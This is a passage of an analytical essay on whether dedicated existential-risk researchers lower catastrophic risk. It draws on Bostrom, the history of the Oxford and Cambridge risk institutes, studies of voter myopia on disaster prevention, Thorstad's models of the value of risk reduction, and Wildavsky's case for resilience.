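# Do dedicated risk researchers reduce catastrophic risk?

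## The claim, and why quiet years cannot test it

A risk specialist is someone whose main job is to study, warn of or prevent rare catastrophes, which are unlikely in any one year but could kill a large part of humanity. Some work in universities, others in government programmes or campaign groups. Their defenders think a healthy society needs them because almost nobody else has a reason to attend to a danger that may not arrive for centuries. Critics, including the economists Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen and the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison, think most protection comes from general mechanisms that nobody designed with rare catastrophes in mind: growth, markets, science, courts, the press, elections and ordinary regulation.

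Astronomers who map near-Earth objects are probably the least controversial example of dedicated risk researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), named NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Tracking Program as a fairly cheap way to counter one of the lesser dangers. Bostrom also founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where a team working on biological threats was drawing attention to an epidemic in Wuhan shortly before the first COVID-19 lockdowns, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bliss (2024), in *Existential Advocacy*, studied legal advocates who try to represent future generations, who cannot instruct them or complain about their work. Bliss observed one organisation from the inside and interviewed 53 people. One interviewee reported that lawmakers tend to answer that they have "so many crocodiles closer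 to the boat", meaning more immediate problems.

### The field and its institutions

Bostrom's 2002 paper supplied the central term, existential risk. He sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would suffer), and he called a risk existential when it was both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut down its potential. A conventional world war did not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover, and neither did a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reworded the second half of the definition to cover the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development".

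What counts as an existential risk depends on which futures count as desirable. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom's scheme treats a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, even if people go on living sustainably and fairly for a billion years. An existential risk can be defined more plainly, without settling that dispute, as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover.

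Bostrom's institute opened in 2005 with enough money to pay a few people for three years. The money was a small part of IT entrepreneur James Martin's gift to Oxford of more than £70 million, then the largest in the university's history. According to Ough, the institute worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement at first, and made the risks of new technology its main focus only in the early 2010s.

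Cambridge followed in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* lists its founders as the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They announced it before they had premises or long-term money, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. The South China Morning Post quoted Rees on the centre's premise that the main threats to human survival now come from people rather than nature.

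Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds". Staff had invented a unit of bureaucratic effort, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant paid into their account. A former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute had done itself serious harm by being uncooperative. In its own statement, reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university thanked the researchers and gave no reason for the closure. The fullest insider history, Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), opens with a warning that it is neither unbiased nor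 complete.

The parties do not seem to have argued about whether the institute had made anyone safer. Niel Bowerman, once its assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world", neither of which measures risk. The closure doesn't show what happens without such researchers either, because many of the staff carried on elsewhere and, by the institute's own account, AI companies, government agencies and other research centres now pursue its topics.

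### Three claims that people run together

Three claims need separate evidence: that society should have some risk specialists, that those it has had so far have lowered the risk, and that adding more would lower it further. A person can accept the first while doubting either of the others.

The argument for having some specialists usually starts from the nature of the danger. Bostrom held that humanity cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing predicted dangers, from resilience, which means building the capacity to cope with whatever comes. Bostrom's point, if it holds, is a reason to pay somebody to do the anticipating, but not a reason to think that the people who took the job have done it well.

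Cremer and Kemp hold this position. Both worked in the field, at the Oxford and Cambridge centres. They call the study of global catastrophe vital, but they judge its existing approaches unfit for purpose and think these approaches may even increase harm.

A long argument on the discussion site LessWrong was about the same gap. In *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms*, Roko complained that humanity has no official agency dedicated to its own survival over the medium and long term. One commenter replied that the post gave no evidence that anything effective could be done. Roko answered that a lack of evidence for a remedy does not prove there is none. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a remedy would work, and much of the writing on both sides goes little further.

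Doubts about expanding the field are a separate matter. In 2002 Bostrom remarked that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risk. In a field that empty, the first few researchers might well find something important. The field has since grown on large philanthropic gifts, so an argument from neglect that was good in 2002 needs new support today. Conversely, someone might think that past specialists achieved nothing because there were too few of them, and so want to hire more.

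The counterfactual effect of risk specialists is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Their marginal effect is the difference a few more would make, given those already at work. Suppose a specialist describes a danger two years before ordinary scientists would have noticed it. The counterfactual effect is the benefit of knowing about the danger two years earlier, which could be large or zero.

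The marginal effect of risk research is hard to estimate even in a small case, such as one at the Oxford institute. Jan Kulveit led a COVID-19 forecasting project there during the first wave and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because the grant would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Former staff described this to Ough as a real loss caused by the bureaucracy, and perhaps it was. The size of the loss depends on what other forecasters were already supplying and on whether any government would have acted differently with one more forecast.

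### Lowering a risk and learning that it was low

Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts this as an existential risk at the time, because he defines risk by what people know when they must decide. By that definition, whoever established that the atmosphere would not ignite eliminated the risk. In another sense, they made nobody safer, because the danger had never existed.

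Particle accelerators raise the same issue. Some people have speculated that a collision might create a small black hole or start some other runaway process. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays collide at far higher energy densities in nature without doing so. Such work is useful because a different answer would have given the experimenters a reason to stop. Bostrom proposed a public watchdog that could commission these reviews in advance, because existing ones often relied on researchers with a stake in the experiment. Still, a field could produce many reassuring findings without preventing a single death. When specialists lower their estimate of a risk, the risk itself may have fallen, or they may only have learned more about it.

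### What fifty quiet years can show

Specialists have worked on catastrophic risk for decades, and no global catastrophe on the feared scale has occurred. The arithmetic does not support concluding from this record either that they are succeeding or that the danger was always slight and they were never needed.

If the annual risk of catastrophe is a constant *p* and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At an annual risk of 0.1%, the chance of fifty quiet years is 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or 95.1%. If specialists cut the risk in half, to 0.05%, the chance would be 0.9995<sup>50</sup>, or 97.5%. Fifty quiet years are therefore likely whether or not specialists halve the risk.

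By Bayes' rule, an observer learns little from half a century of peace. Someone who began with even odds between "they halved the risk" and "they did nothing" should multiply those odds by 97.5/95.1, or about 1.025. This raises the probability that they halved the risk from 50% to 50.6%. The table repeats the calculation for higher and lower risks.

| Annual risk if specialists do nothing | Annual risk if they halve it | Chance of 50 quiet years, without and with the halving | Belief in the halving after 50 quiet years, starting from 50% | Quiet years needed to reach 95% belief |
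|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 60.5% and 77.8% | 56.3% | about 580 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 95.1% and 97.5% | 50.6% | about 5,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 99.5% and 99.8% | 50.1% | about 59,000 |

The same test cannot settle much larger disagreements either. Bliss reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, while William MacAskill suggests a figure probably below 1%. If those rates had applied to the past fifty years, the chance of no catastrophe would have been about 91% on Ord's figure and 99.5% on a figure of 1%. An observer who began by giving the two estimates equal odds would now favour the lower one by 52 to 48.

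Halving the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.05% would still be a huge achievement, because it would lower the chance of catastrophe over fifty years by 2.4 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, some eight billion people, that reduction would save about 190 million lives in expectation. Yet it would be very hard to tell an effect of that size from no effect by looking at the record.

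For extinction, the record may be even weaker evidence than the table implies. Bostrom points out that if life on nearly every Earth-like planet died out early, any observers would still find themselves on one of the exceptions, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived. If that reasoning is right, fifty years without extinction are no evidence about the rate. Bostrom himself describes the methodology here as very complex and in need of more foundational work, so it seems unwise to rely on it heavily, and the ordinary calculation already yields almost no information without it.

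Near misses add some data, but people first have to agree on how near they were to disaster, and participants in a LessWrong thread disagreed. One commenter argued that if the risks were high, history would contain many narrow escapes, and said it doesn't. Roko replied with four occasions in the Cold War. The commenter thought the danger of the Cuban missile crisis was vastly overstated. Another participant noted that some kinds of disaster follow a power law, meaning that the few most extreme events cause most of the damage, so a run of mild decades offers little reassurance.

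Even a perfect measurement of catastrophic risk would not show whether dedicated researchers reduced it. If we knew that the annual risk had halved since the 1970s, the cause could still be treaties, richer and more capable states, better medicine, or the researchers' work. We cannot observe how the risk would have changed without the researchers.

The evidence therefore has to be indirect. Harms common enough to count rarely resemble a global catastrophe, and there are few cases of the dangers that do.

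- Theory can show who has a reason to attend to a rare danger and who lacks one, and therefore where a specialist could make a difference.
- Experiments can show whether people with an assignment to dissent or to look for danger judge better than others, at least on questions whose answers soon come in.
- Data from hospitals, banks and employers can show whether harm fell after an organisation made somebody responsible for preventing it.
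- Historical cases can show whether a particular warning led to a particular decision, by process tracing, which means testing a causal claim about one case by checking documents and dates for each step the claim requires.
- The COVID-19 pandemic can show whether preparation for a disaster that specialists had predicted helped when one arrived.
- Surveys and counts can show how many specialists there are, which policies they have touched and what they themselves believe about the risk.
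- The recent record in artificial intelligence can show what companies and governments changed after risk-focused researchers pressed them to.
- Studies of warnings that backfired can show whether the effect is sometimes negative, for instance through an information hazard, a harm that arises because true information spreads.

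## Theory: why rare dangers go unattended and what a few specialists could add

The theoretical case for risk specialists starts with incentives. Markets, courts, elections and scientific careers all reward attention to dangers that recur, but give almost nobody a reason to work on a catastrophe that may not come for centuries. Supporters add that the damage would be large enough to justify some attention even at very low odds, and that a few people entering an empty field can do a lot of good. A critic can reject any of these claims without rejecting the others, but the case depends most on the claim about how much a few people can do.

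### Who gains from preventing a catastrophe

Protection from a global catastrophe is what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can withhold it from people who refuse to pay. A laboratory that stopped a lethal pandemic would protect everyone, including those who had paid nothing towards its work. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, applies this to governments, each of which can hope that another will pay for safer laboratories or better disease surveillance. Suppose a country has a twentieth of the world's people and its government counts only their interests. It will stop paying once an extra dollar spent on safety brings the world less than twenty dollars of benefit, although the world would gain from more spending until the benefit fell to one dollar.

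Leigh adds that the people with the most to lose from extinction do not exist yet, so they cannot vote, buy insurance or sue. He also thinks companies are biased towards inventing powerful technologies over safeguards, because they keep the profit from a powerful technology, while much of the benefit of a new safeguard goes to their rivals and to later generations.

Free-riding explains why governments would spend too little, but not why a large, rich country would spend next to nothing. The United States has about 340 million people, and its agencies commonly value the prevention of one death at $10 million or more. It should therefore be willing to spend $20 million a year to save two Americans in expectation, which for a danger that would kill everybody means lowering its annual probability by about 6 in a billion. That should be well worth it even to a country that cares only about its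 own citizens, provided the money achieves anything at all. The Australian Treasury lecture cites estimates by the economist Charles Jones that support the same conclusion. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of GDP each year on reducing existential risk from AI is justified even if future generations are given no weight, and his baseline figure is above 8%. Those percentages depend on how high the risk is and how well money reduces it, but something besides free-riding seems to be holding governments back.

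Courts ordinarily make companies careful by making them pay for the harm they do, but a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets runs a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the firm expects to pay at most $1 million of it, because bankruptcy cancels the rest. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a reason to spend only up to $1 million a year on removing the hazard. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Insurance helps only until the insurer goes bankrupt too, and no court would exist after human extinction. A regulator can impose safety rules beforehand, but someone has to work out what those rules should be without having seen the accident.

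### Voters, relief and prevention

A government could do that work if voters rewarded it. The best-known evidence that they don't comes from ordinary natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal spending and disaster damage in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They defined relief as money the government paid out after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness as money for flood control, firefighter training and similar work in advance. They compared each county with itself at other elections, controlling for nationwide swings, recent damage and the incumbent party's previous vote.

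Where relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Federal spending largely fit these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

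Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the neglected spending was worth. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Since damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and preparedness cost $670 million over two cycles, each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single cycle, and about $15 once they added the discounted benefits of later years. The $7.37 estimate is rough, with a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is a good return. They warn that the figure is an average, and that an additional dollar would probably prevent less damage if the government had already funded the most urgent projects.

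Voters may ignore prevention spending because its benefits are shared. They rewarded relief only when it arrived as direct payments to individuals, and relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris won no detectable votes. Prevention projects that started and finished within one presidential term did no better than the rest, which counts against the idea that voters credit the wrong president. Memory of a disaster also fades. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern, although part of that fall must come from the switch from two priorities to one. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) found that French mayors who had adopted prevention plans also got no reward for them at the next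 election.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do want prevention, contrary to the usual reading of this evidence. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked which kind of spending the government should put first. Prevention beat relief by 69% to 20%, with majorities even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. They also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Survey answers commit people to nothing, so they also looked at state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of the eleven that legislatures had put on general-election ballots (82%), compared with 75% of all such measures over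 a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a disaster.

The two sets of results are compatible if voters favour prevention but rarely hear about it. The news covers the disasters that lead to relief spending, but rarely covers a flood that a better levee prevented. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a survey by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino that traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing information and misconceptions rather than to a lack of personal experience with disaster. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports an experiment with state legislators and the public. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, but Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that legislators believe otherwise.

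A president who wants re-election faces the same incentive whether voters are indifferent or only uninformed. But a specialist who publicises a danger and the measures against it would accomplish little if voters were indifferent, and perhaps a good deal if they were only uninformed. There is a hint in Healy and Malhotra that they are uninformed. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency ran a highly visible preparedness scheme in 57 communities, and the change in the incumbent party's vote was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes. None of these studies concerns a catastrophe that has never happened. Floods come back every few years and give voters at least some chance to learn, so it would be surprising if elections worked better for a danger voters have never experienced.

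### How unlikely is too unlikely to study?

Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows two comparisons from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one may kill the patient. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks that dismissing a catastrophic danger similarly requires much stronger evidence than looking into it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to be as sure as the stakes required.

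Price also expects good safety advice to be unwelcome. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets argued for hours against launching in the cold, but NASA officials and then the company's own managers overrode them. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's managers were aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. The booster engineers did speak up, but experiments suggest many people would rather not pass on bad news at all.

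Price suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark for AI. It has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, which he offers as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. The limit is crude because a flight lasts a few hours, and he doesn't say whether the limit applies to a year, a product or the whole development of the technology. A bigger difficulty is that with so low a limit, a great many dangers would qualify for attention. An inventive person can think of dozens of ways for humanity to die out, and no society can investigate all of them at length. Price's principle is a good guide to weighing probability against damage, but choosing among the dangers also requires knowing whether studying them would make them less likely.

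The philosopher Richard Chappell defends a similar conclusion for people who suspect that the risk is low. Reasonable ways to estimate the risk include extrapolating from humanity's long survival, deferring to experts on each danger, and judging the arguments directly, and some of these methods give alarming figures. Someone who is unsure which method is best should give each some weight, and then the overall estimate can't be tiny. For example, a person who is 90% confident in a view that puts the risk this century at zero and 10% confident in one that puts it at one in ten would estimate it at 1%. Chappell himself leans towards about 1% and regards anything from 0.1% to 5% as reasonable, though he admits that the numbers are more or less made up.

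He compares the case to living near a nuclear power station, where neighbours want safety engineers even though an accident is very unlikely. He rejects devoting nearly all of the world's resources to existential risk, but he also thinks 0.001% would be imprudently little. World output is above $100 trillion a year, so even 0.001% would be over $1 billion a year.

Averages of this kind depend heavily on the most pessimistic estimate included. More importantly, someone who doesn't know whether the risk is 0.1% or 5% is unlikely to know whether a hundred researchers would reduce it, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Chappell's argument supports spending some money to find out, but it gives weaker support to any particular programme.

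### Why researchers crowd into the same work

Scientists choose many of their own problems, so curiosity or ambition might lead some of them to a neglected danger without anyone arranging it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher modelled this sort of choice in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined a community of researchers with one problem and two methods for solving it. Each method is more likely to succeed when more people use it, but each extra person adds less than the one before. If every researcher picks the method that looks more promising, they all pick the same one, and the community loses any chance of solving the problem with the other.

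Kitcher then supposed that researchers care about credit, and that whoever solves the problem wins a prize. A researcher's chance of winning is now the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As more people use the better method, someone will eventually have a better chance of winning by switching to the worse one. Kitcher's main point was that the desire for credit therefore spreads researchers out. But it does not spread them out far enough, because credit-seekers keep switching until the *average* chance per person is equal on both methods, whereas the community does best when the *last person added* to each method contributes equally.

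An invented example illustrates the size of the two effects. Suppose fifty researchers can choose between two methods, only one of which can work. A group of *n* people would succeed with probability 0.6(1 − e<sup>−*n*/10</sup>) on the first method and 0.3(1 − e<sup>−*n*/10</sup>) on the second. If everyone joins the first, the community has a 60% chance of success. Researchers seeking credit would settle with 36 on the first and 14 on the second, which raises the chance to 81%. The best division is 28 and 22, which gives 83%.

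On these numbers, researchers driven by ambition do nearly as well as a wise planner would. The model supports the case for risk specialists only if the prize for working on a rare danger is small or comes too late, which seems plausible. A researcher who explains a common disease can expect colleagues to confirm the result within a few years, but someone whose work prevents a catastrophe in 2300 will not live to receive the prize.

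### An illustrative allocation

Suppose a common danger and a rare one each carry an expected loss of 100. The common danger often does moderate harm, and the rare one has a small chance of doing enormous harm. Suppose *n* workers working on either danger reduce its expected loss by the fraction 1 − e<sup>−*n*/20</sup>. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

If all 100 workers are on the common danger, they remove 99.3% of its expected loss. Moving ten of them to the rare danger leaves ninety on the common one and raises its expected loss by 100(e<sup>−4.5</sup> − e<sup>−5</sup>), or 0.44. The move reduces the expected loss from the rare danger by 100(1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>), or 39.3. The reduction is ninety times the increase, entirely because the common danger had 100 workers and the rare one had none.

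If credit is proportional to the loss removed and shared equally among the people working on a danger, each of the 100 people working on the common danger earns 0.99. A lone pioneer on the rare danger would remove 4.88 and, with full credit for it, would move at once. But if work on the rare danger is rewarded at less than about a fifth of the rate for equally valuable work on the common danger, the pioneer would earn less by moving, so all 100 stay. An employer who pays people specifically to study the rare danger makes up the missing reward. This is probably the best theoretical argument for having risk specialists as a distinct profession.

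It assumes that an hour of work on the rare danger is as productive as an hour on the common one. Work on the rare danger may be less productive, because people preparing for something unprecedented may go wrong for decades without finding out, whereas doctors who treat a common illness see whether their patients recover. The table shows how the effect of transferring ten workers changes as their productivity on the rare danger falls.

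| Productivity on the rare danger, compared with the common one | Expected loss the ten remove | Cost of taking them off the common danger | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 39.3 | 0.44 | 38.9 |
| One tenth | 4.88 | 0.44 | 4.44 |
| One hundredth | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| One thousandth | 0.05 | 0.44 | −0.39 |

If the work is only a hundredth as productive as the example assumes, the case for it almost vanishes, and at about 1/114 it fails. Robin Hanson thinks that early work on a distant danger is mostly unproductive, so he could accept everything else in the example and still reject its conclusion. How much such work achieves is a factual question that reasoning about neglect cannot answer.

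The marginal effect also shrinks as the field grows, even with equal productivity. Moving a second group of ten would remove a further 23.9 from the rare danger. Moving a fifth would remove 5.3 but add 3.2 elsewhere, and moving a sixth would do more harm than good. The argument for expanding the field because the danger is neglected therefore depends on roughly how many specialists it already has.

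### What a hundred specialists would have to achieve

A funder can compare hiring specialists with other uses of the money. Suppose 100 specialists cost $200,000 each per year, or $20 million in total, and a good health programme can save a life for $5,000. Spent on the health programme, the $20 million would save 4,000 lives. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the specialists would match this if a year of their work lowered its probability by 4,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 5 in 10 million. For a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity, the required reduction is 5 in a million.

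This calculation counts only people alive today. The required reduction is absolute, so how hard it is to achieve depends on how much risk there is to remove. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the specialists have to lower it to 0.09995%, a cut of one part in two thousand. If it is one in a million a year, they have to halve it.

No study could detect an effect of this size. Fifty years without a catastrophe would provide little evidence of whether the risk had halved or stayed the same. Telling an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 0.09995% would take about 30 billion years by the usual statistical standards. Researchers could instead count something more common, such as treaties signed or vaccines stockpiled, but they could not convert the count into a probability of catastrophe, because nobody knows how much each treaty or vaccine lowers it.

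This makes the threshold easy to meet in theory. If someone believes there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the hundred specialists lower the annual risk by 5 in 10,000, the expected reduction is 5 in 10 million, which is enough. But if they also see an equal chance that the specialists raise the risk by the same amount, the expected reduction is zero. No observation contradicts either opinion.

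### If the risk stays high, survival is worth less

Many advocates would say that this sum leaves out nearly everything that matters, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines this claim as the astronomical value thesis, which holds that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. People who hold this thesis often also believe that the risk is very high, and Thorstad shows that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile.

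He starts from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same probability *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is then (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, and the expected value of the world, with its whole future, is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

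At a risk of 20% a century, the world is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. Getting through it secures the present century, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The value of the action is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a given fraction raises the chance of survival more, but the future it saves is shorter in exact proportion. Halving a 20% risk or a 2% risk is worth half a century of human life, and removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

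A century of human life has enormous but not astronomical value. Thorstad points out that cutting the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of that value, and that lifting several people out of poverty might well be better.

He then tries to save the thesis by relaxing the model's assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century's value. If value grows with the square of that number, the same proportional cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value, and nearly 50,000 times if the risk is only 0.2%. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of the present century's value. In each version, the higher people think the risk is, the less they should expect to gain by reducing it.

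Cutting risk would again have a very large value if the danger were temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the means to destroy itself and has not yet learned to manage them. Thorstad models it as *N* centuries of high risk, followed by a permanent drop to a much lower level. The main benefit of cutting this century's risk is then *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> times the value of the safe future. The table gives the total value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life.

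| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The period of danger has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be extremely low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, while the second is almost certain to die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time.

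Thorstad considers three reasons to expect that safety will come soon and finds none convincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how wisdom would reduce risk enough. Even perfect unity between nations would not be enough, because a government that now represents a twentieth of the world's people would then care about twenty times as many, and Thorstad argues that risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

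Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best defences, but objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame technology, and assumes that societies spend the right amount on a global public good. Settling other planets, the third hope, would protect against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the combined natural risk for the coming century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all risks, and Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars would be safe from an engineered pandemic.

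Chappell replies that nobody needs to be convinced by any of this, only to give a time of perils some chance of being real. If someone gives a 5% chance to the most favourable case in the table and otherwise accepts the simple model, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth about 8 centuries, compared with 0.1 centuries on the simple model alone. Chappell thinks two routes to lasting safety are at least possible. Humanity might spread so far among the stars that no disaster could reach everyone, or a safely designed artificial intelligence might strengthen protection much more than it strengthens attack. Thorstad sets the second route aside in *High risk, low reward* on the grounds that it raises too many separate questions, so his case against a time of perils is incomplete on the point that many pessimists care about most.

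The reply doesn't reassure me much, though, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the favourable case more than doubles the value.

That sensitivity is a reason for both sides to be less confident. Thorstad grants that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth funding purely for the sake of people alive now, and his model doesn't change the threshold of 5 in 10 million, which gave no weight to future generations.

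## Theory: the case that growth, varied institutions and trial and error do most of the work

Critics of dedicated risk research argue that people are bad at predicting which catastrophe is coming, and that wealth and general knowledge help against nearly all of them. They conclude that a society that wants to be safe should get richer and keep many different institutions experimenting. In their view, specialists add a little at best, and the precautions they recommend may do harm if they slow growth.

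### Wildavsky on error and wealth

Wildavsky gave the fullest version of the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, such as banning a drug that might turn out to be dangerous, from resilience, such as having a drug industry that can invent treatments for new diseases. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

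One of his reasons was that safety and danger often come from the same activity. Jogging raises the chance of a heart attack during the run and lowers it over the rest of the week, so someone who avoided every dangerous hour would end up less healthy. Another was that people need some errors to learn from. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, describes a decentralised society as one in which many people make small ventures into the unknown. Some of these end badly and everyone else learns what to avoid, which can't happen if a central authority forbids the ventures.

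Suppose a new technology causes an accident once in every 1,000 uses, and nobody knows this. If people in different places use it 5,000 times, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or 99.3%. If an accident kills ten people and everyone stops using the technology after the first, ten people die and society discovers a hazard that a committee might have missed.

Wildavsky also saw wealth as a source of safety. *Richer is Safer* (Wildavsky, 1980) reports that from 1870 to 1970 every increase in industrialisation and wealth, except possibly at the highest levels, came with greater safety from accident and disease. A later version of the article (Wildavsky, 1981) cites British data in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. Illness also makes people poor, which weakens the British comparison, but the improvement over the century is harder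 to dispute. Econlib's *Risk and Safety* adds that how a country organises its economy also matters. It reports that communist countries used two to four times as much energy and material per unit of output as capitalist ones, and that these included the most polluted countries in the world.

All these figures measure harms that happen every year. The century that Wildavsky praised also produced the hydrogen bomb, which has barely affected death rates so far. Since mortality tables leave out disasters that haven't happened yet, a richer society could be safer from every recorded cause of death and still be in more danger overall.

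Wildavsky also warned that governments make particular groups safer at the expense of society as a whole. If lost income leads to deaths, an expensive precaution can kill more people than it saves. This argument counts against costly precautions much more than against the people who study them. Suppose, as a round figure, that one extra person dies for every $100 million of income that society gives up. Spending the $20 million a year on a hundred specialists would then cause a fifth of a death a year. If they persuaded governments to adopt rules costing 0.1% of world output, about $100 billion a year, those rules would cause 1,000 deaths a year. To save as many lives as they took, the rules would have to lower the annual probability of all eight billion people dying by 1 in 8 million.

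Whether anticipation or resilience does more good depends largely on how well people can predict disasters. Suppose a government can spend the same sum either on halving the damage from one named danger or on cutting the damage from any danger by a tenth. If its advisers have a 10% chance of naming the disaster that comes, the targeted spending removes 5% of the expected damage and the general spending removes 10%. The targeted spending is better only if the advisers have more than a 20% chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why both sides can be right about different dangers, since astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit decades ahead but nobody can predict a new virus that way.

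### Deutsch on problems nobody can foresee

The physicist David Deutsch argues that such predictions will usually fail. The dangers of the next few centuries, and their remedies, depend on what people discover in the meantime, and nobody can predict a discovery in any detail without already having made it. In Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he traces all evils to a lack of knowledge and holds that only the laws of physics limit how much knowledge people can create. On this view, a society should protect its general ability to solve problems. In his talk *Chemical scum that dream of distant quasars*, Deutsch (2005) compares this with medicine, which would achieve little if doctors stopped looking for cures and worked only on prevention.

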